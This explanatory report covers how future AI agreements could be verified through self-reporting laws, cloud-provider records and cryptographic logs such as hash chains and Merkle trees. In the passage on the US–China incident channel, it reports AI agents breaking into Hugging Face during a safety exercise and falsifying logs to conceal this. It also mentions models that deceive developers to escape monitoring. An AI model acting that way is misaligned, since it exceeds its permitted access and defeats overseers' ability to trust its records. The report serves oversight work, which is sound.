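# Cryptographic audit trails and self-reporting as first steps in verifying AI agreements

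## Why verification would begin with records

Verifying an AI agreement means checking whether a state or company that has accepted limits on its AI development keeps to them. The state or company being checked is the inspected party (often the "prover" in technical papers), and the state or body checking it is the verifier. Such agreements are mostly hypothetical. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have published no limits on training AI models and no terms for verification.

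In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of scientists who advise the Secretary-General, wrote in *Verification of Frontier AI* that monitoring inside AI chips would take years, so verification would need to begin with other techniques, such as cryptographic audit trails, self-reporting or both. An audit trail is a record of events in order, which someone else can check later; it is cryptographic when mathematical techniques make later changes to it detectable. In self-reporting, the inspected party makes declarations, which are statements about its own activities under an agreement or law. In both cases the inspected party usually produces the record and has a reason to falsify it.

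This matters more when a violation would be hard to see without the record. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) likens AI to nuclear arms control, where information about the other side may be incomplete, sensitive and deliberately obscured. States fear that disclosure will expose military or industrial weaknesses, and companies fear it will reveal the methods that keep them ahead of competitors. The verifier may also need to keep its tests secret, because a test of whether a model understands biological weapons may contain some of that knowledge, and a developer who sees it in advance can train the model to pass.

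### Three rules and one data centre

What a verifier would have to establish depends on the rule. Three sample rules cover most of the difficulties:

- A cap on training compute. No training run may use more than, say, 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total measures the size of a run.
- A ban on training at a given site. The chips there may run finished models for users but may not train new ones.
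- Approved models only. The operator may run the models on an agreed list and no others.

Take a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the operator gets 40% of that peak in practice. The whole site then performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. It reaches the cap after 2.5 million seconds, which is 29 days, and could complete twelve runs of that size in a year.

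To check compliance with the cap, a verifier needs to know how many chips ran, for how many hours and at what rate. It also needs to know which periods of computation went into the same model. Suppose the operator trains a model for 20 days, saves it, and resumes under a new project name for another 20. Each half uses 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP and appears to comply with the cap, but the finished model took 1.4 × 10^26.

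To check compliance with the site ban, the verifier needs to know what kind of work the chips did. A chip count cannot show this, because the same chips can train a model or serve one.

A hash identifies a model without anyone having to read it. It is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes, and nobody can recover the file from it. The agreed list of approved models could consist of hashes, and the operator would log the hash of each model it loads. Even a small update to an approved model would need a new approval, because it changes the hash. A log alone cannot establish that the recorded hash came from the model that is actually running.

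### The Scientific Advisory Board's argument

The Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For AI, it adds that verification must not compromise the security of the system or reveal proprietary information. The Board says verification is meant to detect violations, deter them, and let compliant parties show that they comply.

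Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, is not yet good enough to prove a model's inner workings to an outsider, and developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Verifiers can instead examine how a model is made and used. The Board lists several things they could verify now or soon: how much computing power a developer has and how it divides that power between training and use, where the hardware is, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its safety procedures.

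It names four routes to such evidence. Human auditors can examine a developer, given some access and trust. Software can produce audit trails that are difficult to falsify. Hardware can attest to how a developer uses it. Legal protection for whistleblowers can let employees confirm or contradict their employer's claims. The routes can support one another, since an employee may report a training run that is missing from the audit trail.

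The Board favours verifying computing power, or "compute", for five reasons. Frontier models need it, and the amount used to train them has doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase. Large installations are physical and therefore easier to detect than data or algorithms. A state can withhold chips from someone, unlike algorithms, which anyone can copy. Compute can be measured in operations per second, memory or the number of connected devices. Finally, few companies control it, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

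Some of these reasons help a verifier more than others. Concentrated manufacturing makes new chips easier to count as they leave the factory, but it doesn't show what chips already in a data centre are computing. Being able to withhold chips helps with enforcement, but the Board notes that it also makes compute politically contested, because some countries already use export controls. Developers can also get round location-based checks by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

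Using hardware to verify agreements between rivals has further problems. Chips and their software would have to detect and respond to tampering. Several states would have to audit both for secret backdoors, and supply chains would need guarding so that nobody could smuggle or alter chips before installation. The Board estimates that sophisticated on-chip solutions would take "a few years" to develop and to install on a sufficient fraction of the world's compute. Installation matters as much as development because a finished design would not change chips already in service. An incremental approach would therefore begin with audit trails, self-reporting or both.

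Verification could still make some use of hardware at the start. Recent AI chips support confidential computing, which lets two parties run agreed code on their data without showing it to each other. Harack thinks this is probably enough to begin verifying commercial models, but would not rely on it if a state such as the United States or China tried hard to break it. The Board shares this reservation.

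The brief gives much less detail about its own starting point. The Board describes audit trails in one line and does not explain how they would work. It gives more detail on self-reporting, which would at first cover only large training runs. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute would check that notification before granting access. The supplier's check helps when the two are separate companies with separate interests. If the owner of the 100,000-chip data centre trains its own models there, no separate supplier checks the notification, and if the state is the inspected party, a supplier under its jurisdiction may be no more independent than the developer.

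The EU, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives under which developers document and report on their systems, but the Board writes that such reporting "does not replace the need for external oversight and verification". Given that caveat, the case for starting with records is that they are available sooner than on-chip monitoring. Whether they are reliable is a separate question. The brief gives its scientists' independent assessment, which does not necessarily reflect the position of the United Nations.

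### Three questions for any record

A record can mislead in three ways, all known to bookkeepers long before computers. Suppose a shop takes 500 euros in cash one day in March.

The shopkeeper writes 500 in the cash book that evening. In December, with a tax inspection coming, he changes the entry to 50. The record has lost its integrity, because a record has integrity only if nobody has changed it since a given moment.

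Or he writes 50 that same evening and never changes it. The book then has perfect integrity, but the entry is false, so the book lacks correctness, the agreement of the record with what happened.

Or he pockets the cash and writes nothing. Every entry in the book may be true and unaltered, but the book still understates the takings. It lacks completeness, meaning that it doesn't contain everything that belongs in it.

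Cryptography works well for detecting altered entries. At the end of each day, the shopkeeper could publish a hash of the page. This hash is called a commitment because it fixes the content of the record without revealing it. If he later gives the page to an inspector, the inspector can recompute the hash, which will no longer match if a figure has been changed. This check does not detect the other two frauds. If the shopkeeper wrote a false figure of 50 that evening, the hash will still match, and if he never recorded the cash, there is no entry to check.

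The same holds for the data centre. Thirty days of training at 40% of peak come to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly over the cap. If the operator logs a rate of 35% instead, the logged total falls to 9.1 × 10^25 and the run appears legal. A commitment to that log would preserve the false figure. Suppose the operator also leaves 10,000 of the 100,000 chips out of the log. Those chips perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the operator could use them for a run that reaches the cap in 289 days, even if the log for the other 90,000 chips were accurate.

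How much each question matters depends on the rule. Complying with a ban on training at a site means that something did not happen, so verifying it depends almost entirely on whether the records are complete. For a list of approved models, the first concern is correctness, meaning whether the logged hash belongs to the model in use. Completeness comes second, because an operator could run an unapproved model on chips it never mentioned. Verifying the compute cap requires answers to all three questions.

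### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have not yet begun negotiating such terms. Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, within their trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed to continue the talks, which the US side calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

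Neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. States can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, calls for. The analysis casts doubt on arms control for AI in the near term. New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty, expired in February 2026, and great powers show little interest in successor treaties. AI also has both civilian and military uses, which makes cheating harder to detect and states less willing to disclose what they have.

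The September agreement called for a further exchange by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed the next round for 27 November.

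Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should be launched without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contains this understanding. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

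Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and the two governments have yet to settle which operations count as major. The understanding would probably be harder to check than any of the three sample rules, because counting chips or FLOP would not reveal who gave an order.

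The incident channel would depend on records, because a government can pass on only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a China and technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. In one such case in 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A company that relied on falsified logs could unknowingly send its government a false report.

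## What developers report about themselves

Several governments already require AI developers to report on their own work. Companies report to the authorities that regulate them, and none of the laws requires a government to show the reports to a rival state. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects verification to begin with self-reporting, however, and these laws are the closest working example of it.

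As of late November 2026, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. China has required filings for public generative AI services since 2023. All three American laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. They put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

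### Notice before a training run

Advance notice is the most useful report for a verifier enforcing a compute cap, because it leaves time to object. None of the three state laws requires it. Under the California law, reproduced in the legislation database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. But its first public report on the model isn't due until the model's release.

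New York and Illinois will require large developers to register, but registration identifies the company, not its training runs. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Illinois registration statement lists business names, offices, owners and contacts, and false information in it can cost $1,000 a day.

The EU comes closest to requiring advance notice. Article 52 of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the Act's criterion for "high-impact capabilities", or once the developer knows that it will. The Act presumes such capabilities above 10^25 FLOP. The example data centre passes that figure in under three days and could finish a run several times as large within two weeks. The notice is therefore sure to precede the run only if the two weeks start at the planning stage. They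 usually should, since booking 100,000 chips takes planning, but only the developer knows when the plan was made.

China's rules apply to services offered to the public, so a company can train a model without filing anything under them.

The United States went further in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports on ongoing and planned training above 10^26 FLOP, along with the results of safety tests. Owners of any computing cluster with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is exactly the example site's peak, were to report its location and capacity. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

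### Compute used

Under the EU AI Act, the technical documentation for a general-purpose model includes the computing power used to train it, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The developer keeps this file up to date and gives it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to such a request.

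The American state laws use compute to determine which developers they cover, but they don't require developers to report the figure. A compliance guide, National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, advises developers to write a memorandum recording their "computing assumptions" and why the law does or doesn't cover them. The memorandum is internal, and a developer that estimates its model's compute at 9 × 10^25 FLOP concludes that it has nothing to report.

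The definition is still useful because California, New York and Illinois all count later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications towards the threshold. An operator cannot lawfully stay under it by splitting one model's training between two project names, though someone still has to find out that the second project started from the first one's saved model. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

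### Documentation and test results

A developer in California must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a frontier model, giving the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. In addition, they must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage such risks. New York and Illinois impose similar duties, although Illinois won't require a framework until 2028.

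Under AGORA's text of the California law, a model that a company uses only internally needs no transparency report. Instead, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. A government worried about a rival's secret model would care most about models that are never released.

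In the EU, companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models before placing it on the market. The report covers their risk assessment and the measures they have taken.

In China, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the cyberspace authorities. If the company used false material to obtain the filing, the authorities can cancel it and issue a warning. In serious cases, they can also suspend updates and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,400 to $14,000. Losing the filing would harm a company that depends on a public service far more than the fine would.

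California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The prohibition covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause covers only large ones, which face up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also apply to prohibited statements, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that a 2026 amendment reduced these maximums to a tenth of their earlier amounts. Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York now does.

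Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside check. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they followed their frameworks and met their reporting duties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version, gives the auditor access to unredacted documents and forbids the auditor and developer to hold a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result. It may also require the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises and take no copies. The audit provisions do not require the auditor to count chips or recalculate training compute.

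New York relies on a public body instead. A new centre at Binghamton University will help the state's AI office review the safety frameworks that companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

### Incidents

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to the police or another suitable authority. The EU AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which the Code of Practice specifies as two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

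When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models less will discover and report fewer incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes New York's wording, under which the deadline also starts when the developer learns facts that support "a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Illinois uses nearly the same test. This makes it harder to delay a report by leaving an investigation unfinished, but does little about a company that never looks for incidents.

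The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. In California and Illinois, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could still qualify under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring, but only if it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes that judgement before anyone else has seen the facts. Incidents that companies decided not to report would also be missing from the incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

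| Rules | Notice of a training run | Compute figure | Deadline for incidents | Highest penalty for false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Two weeks after the developer knows the model will qualify | In the file, on request | "Without undue delay"; 2–15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 | None | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | $1 million per violation |
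| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | None | None | 72 hours, or 24 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | None | None | 72 hours, or 24 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's filing rules | None | None | Not part of the filing | 100,000 yuan and loss of the filing |

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, compares the accord with CFIUS agreements, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. They use "will" only when they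 promise to meet regularly and set standards. Nobody can show that a company has broken a promise worded as "should", and the accord imposes no legal penalty for breaking either kind.

### Passing a report to another state

If the United States and China agreed on a compute cap and wanted to use their companies' reports to check it, they would first need legal permission to share the reports. California exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from public access. It lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not list foreign governments as recipients. Even American states have not settled how to share reports with each other. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators. The EU could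 in principle share reports abroad, since Article 78 of the AI Act permits the exchange of confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements.

Tax authorities have solved a similar problem through the OECD's Common Reporting Standard. Banks report accounts held by foreign residents to the local tax authority, which sends the data each year to the account holder's country of residence. The more than 100 participating jurisdictions use the same format and definitions, and they agree on what the recipient may do with the data. AI reports do not yet have a common format, common definitions or agreed rules on use. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is above the European threshold but below the American one, so only the European authorities would have a report on it.

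The laws also exclude much of what would worry a rival state. The Illinois General Assembly's text regulates only companies and other nongovernmental bodies, and the EU AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A treaty would therefore need governments to declare their own projects. Fines would not deter false declarations, because no attorney general will sue a laboratory for a false figure that the national government told it to file. A state can also edit its companies' reports before forwarding them.

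Employees are one check on what developers report. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work between states and could test a wide range of claims. Present law protects a different kind of disclosure. California shields certain safety staff who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or responsible colleagues. That provision would not protect an engineer who took the same information to foreign inspectors, and the engineer might well be prosecuted.

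### How complete the disclosures are

Researchers have measured how much developers publish, but not how much of it is true. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by Bommasani and colleagues, used public information to score ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators about the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use after release. The average score was 37 out of 100 and the highest was 54. In the 2024 edition, for which developers submitted reports, the average rose to 58. It fell to 40 in the 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

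The researchers revised their indicators for 2025, so part of the fall in scores may come from harder indicators. The 2025 edition still found that training compute, which a compute cap depends on, was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. A developer earns a point for disclosing a fact whether or not anyone can confirm it, so the index measures how much of the researchers' list a developer discloses, not whether the disclosures are correct.

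In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The CFIUS negotiator considers these more detailed than the 2026 accord. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only slightly above half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero means that public evidence is missing, not necessarily that the company broke its promise, since it may have good security that it does not describe publicly.

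A verifier would most like to see developers' published figures compared with their internal records. No public study appears to have done this, so the rate of false statements is unknown.

### Incentives and secrecy

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues argue that managing the risks of advanced models requires current and reliable information, most of which is held by the companies building them. If these companies reported safety-critical facts to governments, other companies and civil society, the paper argues, developers could manage risks better and governments could write more precise rules. California's legislature reached a similar view after finding that the leading developers voluntarily published safety frameworks but did not all report consistently or in enough detail. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and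 standardised.

This argument is mainly that regulators don't know what is happening and companies can tell them. Verification also has to deal with deceit, and reporting helps less with that. Still, when a company must state a figure, an employee, an auditor or a supplier can contradict a false one.

Whether companies report true figures depends partly on the penalty for lying. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with $500 million in revenue. The European maximum for the same company would be about 3%. A developer that expects a banned training run to put it ahead of its competitors could treat the California fine as a minor expense. Being caught lying would also damage its reputation and its dealings with regulators, but most of these laws provide no routine way to check for false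 reports.

Even honest companies have reasons to disclose little. Competitors can infer from the amount of compute behind a model what it cost and how efficient the developer's methods are. An incident report may describe a weakness that others could exploit before the company has repaired it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that, between states, even basic facts such as location and computing capacity can reveal strategic information. The American laws allow redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The company must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Redactions make a report harder to check, because the numbers most useful for checking it are often the ones a company has grounds to withhold.

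### Checking a declaration with arithmetic

A verifier can test some declarations without any access to the developer's computers, by asking for several numbers that have to fit together.

Two numbers describe the training of a language model. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. D is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or part of one. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. Total training compute is therefore roughly

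C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The hardware gives a separate estimate of the same quantity:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × share of the peak achieved.

Suppose the developer at the example site declares a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters, trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the cap of 10^26. The site performs about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the run should take about 14 days.

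Suppose the developer also declares that the run occupied the whole site for 60 days. In that time the site could perform 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times what the model needed. The chips may have achieved only 9% of their peak instead of 40%, the developer may have repeated parts of the run after a crash, or most of the chips may have been serving customers. The model may also have been larger than declared, or the site may have trained a second one. The unexplained 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough for a run well over the cap.

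Real disclosures can pass this test. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its largest model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same total Meta stated. The model's documentation separately lists 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second for this kind of work, which implies that the chips achieved about 35% of their peak. Meta reported 38 to 43% for the main run, and interruptions or additional training stages could account for the difference. All of these figures come from Meta, so they could be consistent with each other and still be false.

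Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N in the formula must then be the number in use. If the 4 × 10^11-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, the same training would need 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and finish in a day and a half. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and then trains on the better ones, adds compute that the original token count does not include. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6 more, so 10^13 such tokens would add 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to the run in the example. A declaration form that covered only parameters and training data would miss this added compute, which is two thirds of the run's original total.

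A dishonest developer can do the same calculations and report numbers that agree. To hide a second model, it can declare 14 days of training and 46 days of serving customers. But if it had served customers for those 46 days, other records would show their requests and payments. Scher and Thiergart describe a systematic version of this check, called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the operator has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation.

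At the example site, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours. The site provides 144 million chip-hours in sixty days, and the declared model accounts for 33 million of them, leaving 111 million. The operator would have to provide evidence of how it used at least 42 million of those before the remainder became too small for a forbidden run. The calculation does not include unlogged chips.

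### The cloud provider's report

The arithmetic is much more useful when one of the numbers comes from someone other than the developer. Many developers rent their chips, and cloud providers know how many they supplied and for how long because they charge for them. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues propose giving these providers a formal role in regulation, in which they would secure AI systems, keep records for the authorities, verify what customers do and act against violations. They argue that providers can tell how much compute a job used, and whether it was large-scale training or everyday use of a finished model, without reading the customer's data and mostly from information they already have. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites airlines' passenger-list checks and banks' identity checks as precedents for such duties.

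If the developer in the 60-day run rents the site and declares only the 14 days that the model needed, its declaration implies 33 million chip-hours, while the provider reports 144 million. Comparing the two reports reveals a gap of 111 million chip-hours without disclosing the model or its data. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $220 million, which both companies would have to keep out of their accounts to hide the gap.

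The provider's bill is the same whether the customer used the additional 46 days for a hidden model or for a popular chatbot. The claim that providers can tell training from ordinary use therefore matters, and whether it holds depends on who is using the chips. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to classify chip activity from outside measurements such as power consumption when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Activity is easier to classify when it comes from a commercial customer with no special reason to hide it.

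A developer can also divide its work between providers. If it rents 50,000 chips from each of two providers and connects them for a 40-day run, the run uses 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but each provider sees only 6.9 × 10^25, so neither provider's report would look alarming. Only an authority that receives both reports, with the same customer identified in each, can add them up.

Developers and their computing providers could also collude. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it has no separate provider. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and each sells computing power to the company it has invested in. Such a provider keeps separate books, but a scandal would hurt it too, and it might profit from a violation. A government that wants a training run to stay secret can also order both companies to file matching reports.

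A provider should file its report with the authority, using its own meters and invoices, before it sees the customer's declaration. Otherwise it can copy the customer's figure, whether out of laziness or dishonesty. Two companies can defeat this by agreeing on false figures in advance, but they must then make every invoice, tax return and electricity bill match, and all the employees who handle those documents must keep to the same account.

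A developer that rents computing power abroad moves training beyond the reach of its own regulator, but it also leaves part of the evidence with a provider that answers to a different government. If that government takes part in the agreement and has no interest in protecting the developer, the provider's report is a better check than a domestic provider's.

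## How a cryptographic log makes later changes visible

A cloud provider that files its figures before seeing the customer's declaration can no longer adjust them to match. A cryptographic log lets an operator commit to every entry about its data centre in the same way, without showing the entries to anyone until a verifier asks for them.

### From one entry to a chain

Suppose the operator of the example site writes one line each evening, such as "12 March, 100,000 chips, 40% of peak". It runs the line through a hash function and sends the result to the verifier. The most common function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 32 bytes. Anyone who hashes the same line will get the same 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different line that produces them.

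A hash hides a long document well but a short, predictable line badly. A verifier that already knows the date and the number of chips can hash all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The operator therefore puts a long random number r in front of the line before hashing it:

c = H(r || entry)

H is the hash function, and || joins two strings of data end to end. If r has 256 random bits, the verifier would have to try about 10^77 values of r for each possible percentage. The operator opens the commitment later by handing over the line and r. A verifier that needs to keep its test questions secret can use the same method, committing to them before the test and revealing them afterwards to prove that it did not change them.

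The operator then links the entries, so that each new hash takes in the one before it:

h_t = H(h_(t−1) || entry_t)

Here h_t is the hash after entry t. The latest hash depends on every earlier entry and their order, so the verifier only has to keep that one.

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which researchers chained the hashes of ten successive states of a model during training, then slightly altered the third state and recomputed the chain from there, as a forger would. All eight hashes from step 3 to step 10 changed. But the forged chain was internally consistent, and the researchers could detect the change only because they still had the original last hash. An ordinary processor computes more than a million short hashes a second, so an operator could rewrite a year of daily entries almost instantly, and a chain protects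 against this only once an outside party holds a recent hash from it.

The operator also signs the latest hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the operator cannot easily deny having sent the hash. A time-stamping service can establish the date by signing the hash together with the time it arrived, but then the verifier has to trust the service.

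*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) explains how to date a document from public events. If the operator prints the log's hash in a newspaper, the entries must be older than the newspaper. If an entry contains that day's closing share prices, the operator cannot have written it before the markets closed. Together, the two events can narrow the time of writing to a few hours.

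### A tree of four entries

To check an old entry against the end of a chain, a verifier needs everything logged after that entry. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the check much shorter. The operator hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. The operator publishes this final hash, called the root.

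Real hashes are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a toy version with three digits. It hashes an entry by multiplying it by 37 and keeping the last three digits. It combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 7 and the right one by 13, adding the results and again keeping the last three digits. The operator logs the percentage of peak speed on four days as 40, 42, 38 and 39. Later it changes the entry for day 3 from 38 to 35.

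| Part of the tree | Original log | Altered log |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (40) | 480 | 480 |
| Day 2 (42) | 554 | 554 |
| Day 3 (38, later 35) | 406 | **295** |
| Day 4 (39) | 443 | 443 |
| Days 1 and 2 | 562 | 562 |
| Days 3 and 4 | 601 | **824** |
| Root | 747 | **646** |

The change moves up the tree to the root, and a verifier that wrote down 747 will notice that the altered log gives 646.

The operator can easily cheat the toy version by also changing day 4 to 656, which makes the root 747 again. But SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody has found two inputs that give the same one.

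### Two short proofs

Suppose the verifier holds the root 747 and asks about day 3. The operator reveals the entry, 38, and two hashes from the tree, 443 and 562. The verifier hashes 38 to get 406, combines that with 443 to get 601, and combines 562 with 601 to get 747. This matches the root, which proves that the entry is in the log. In a real log with random values added, the verifier would learn nothing about the other days.

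Each time the log doubles in length, the proof needs one more hash. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

The verifier can also check, without seeing any entries, that a newer log extends an older one. The operator published the root 562 after day 2 and the root 747 after day 4. It now sends the verifier one more hash, 601. Combining 562 with 601 gives 747, so the new log still contains the first two days unchanged.

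When the length of the older log is not a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) gives an example in which a log grows from three entries to seven and the proof takes four hashes. By the paper's formula, the proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries takes at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

### Why outsiders must compare roots

The operator could keep both logs in the table and show the foreign verifier the altered one, with root 646, and its own regulator the original, with root 747. Both can ask for proofs that an entry is present and that the log has only grown, and they will receive valid proofs for years because the operator extends both logs correctly. They will find the deception only when they compare roots. The operator signed both roots for the same day, so the verifier and the regulator can show the pair to anyone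 as proof of misconduct.

A witness is an outside body that collects roots for this purpose. Before it signs a new root, it checks that the new log extends the last one it signed. The verifier accepts only roots with enough witness signatures. If the verifier requires signatures from two of three witnesses, the operator can get two conflicting roots accepted only if at least one witness is willing to sign both. If the verifier requires all three signatures, the operator has to corrupt all three witnesses, but one witness going offline can halt the log.

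Witnesses see hashes but not log entries, so secrecy is a weak reason for refusing them. Ensuring that they are independent is harder. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a log kept within the operator's organisation can make tampering evident, but readers still have to trust the operator. Using three agencies of the inspected state as witnesses would add little. An agreement between two rivals could let each side supply one witness and invite a third country to supply another.

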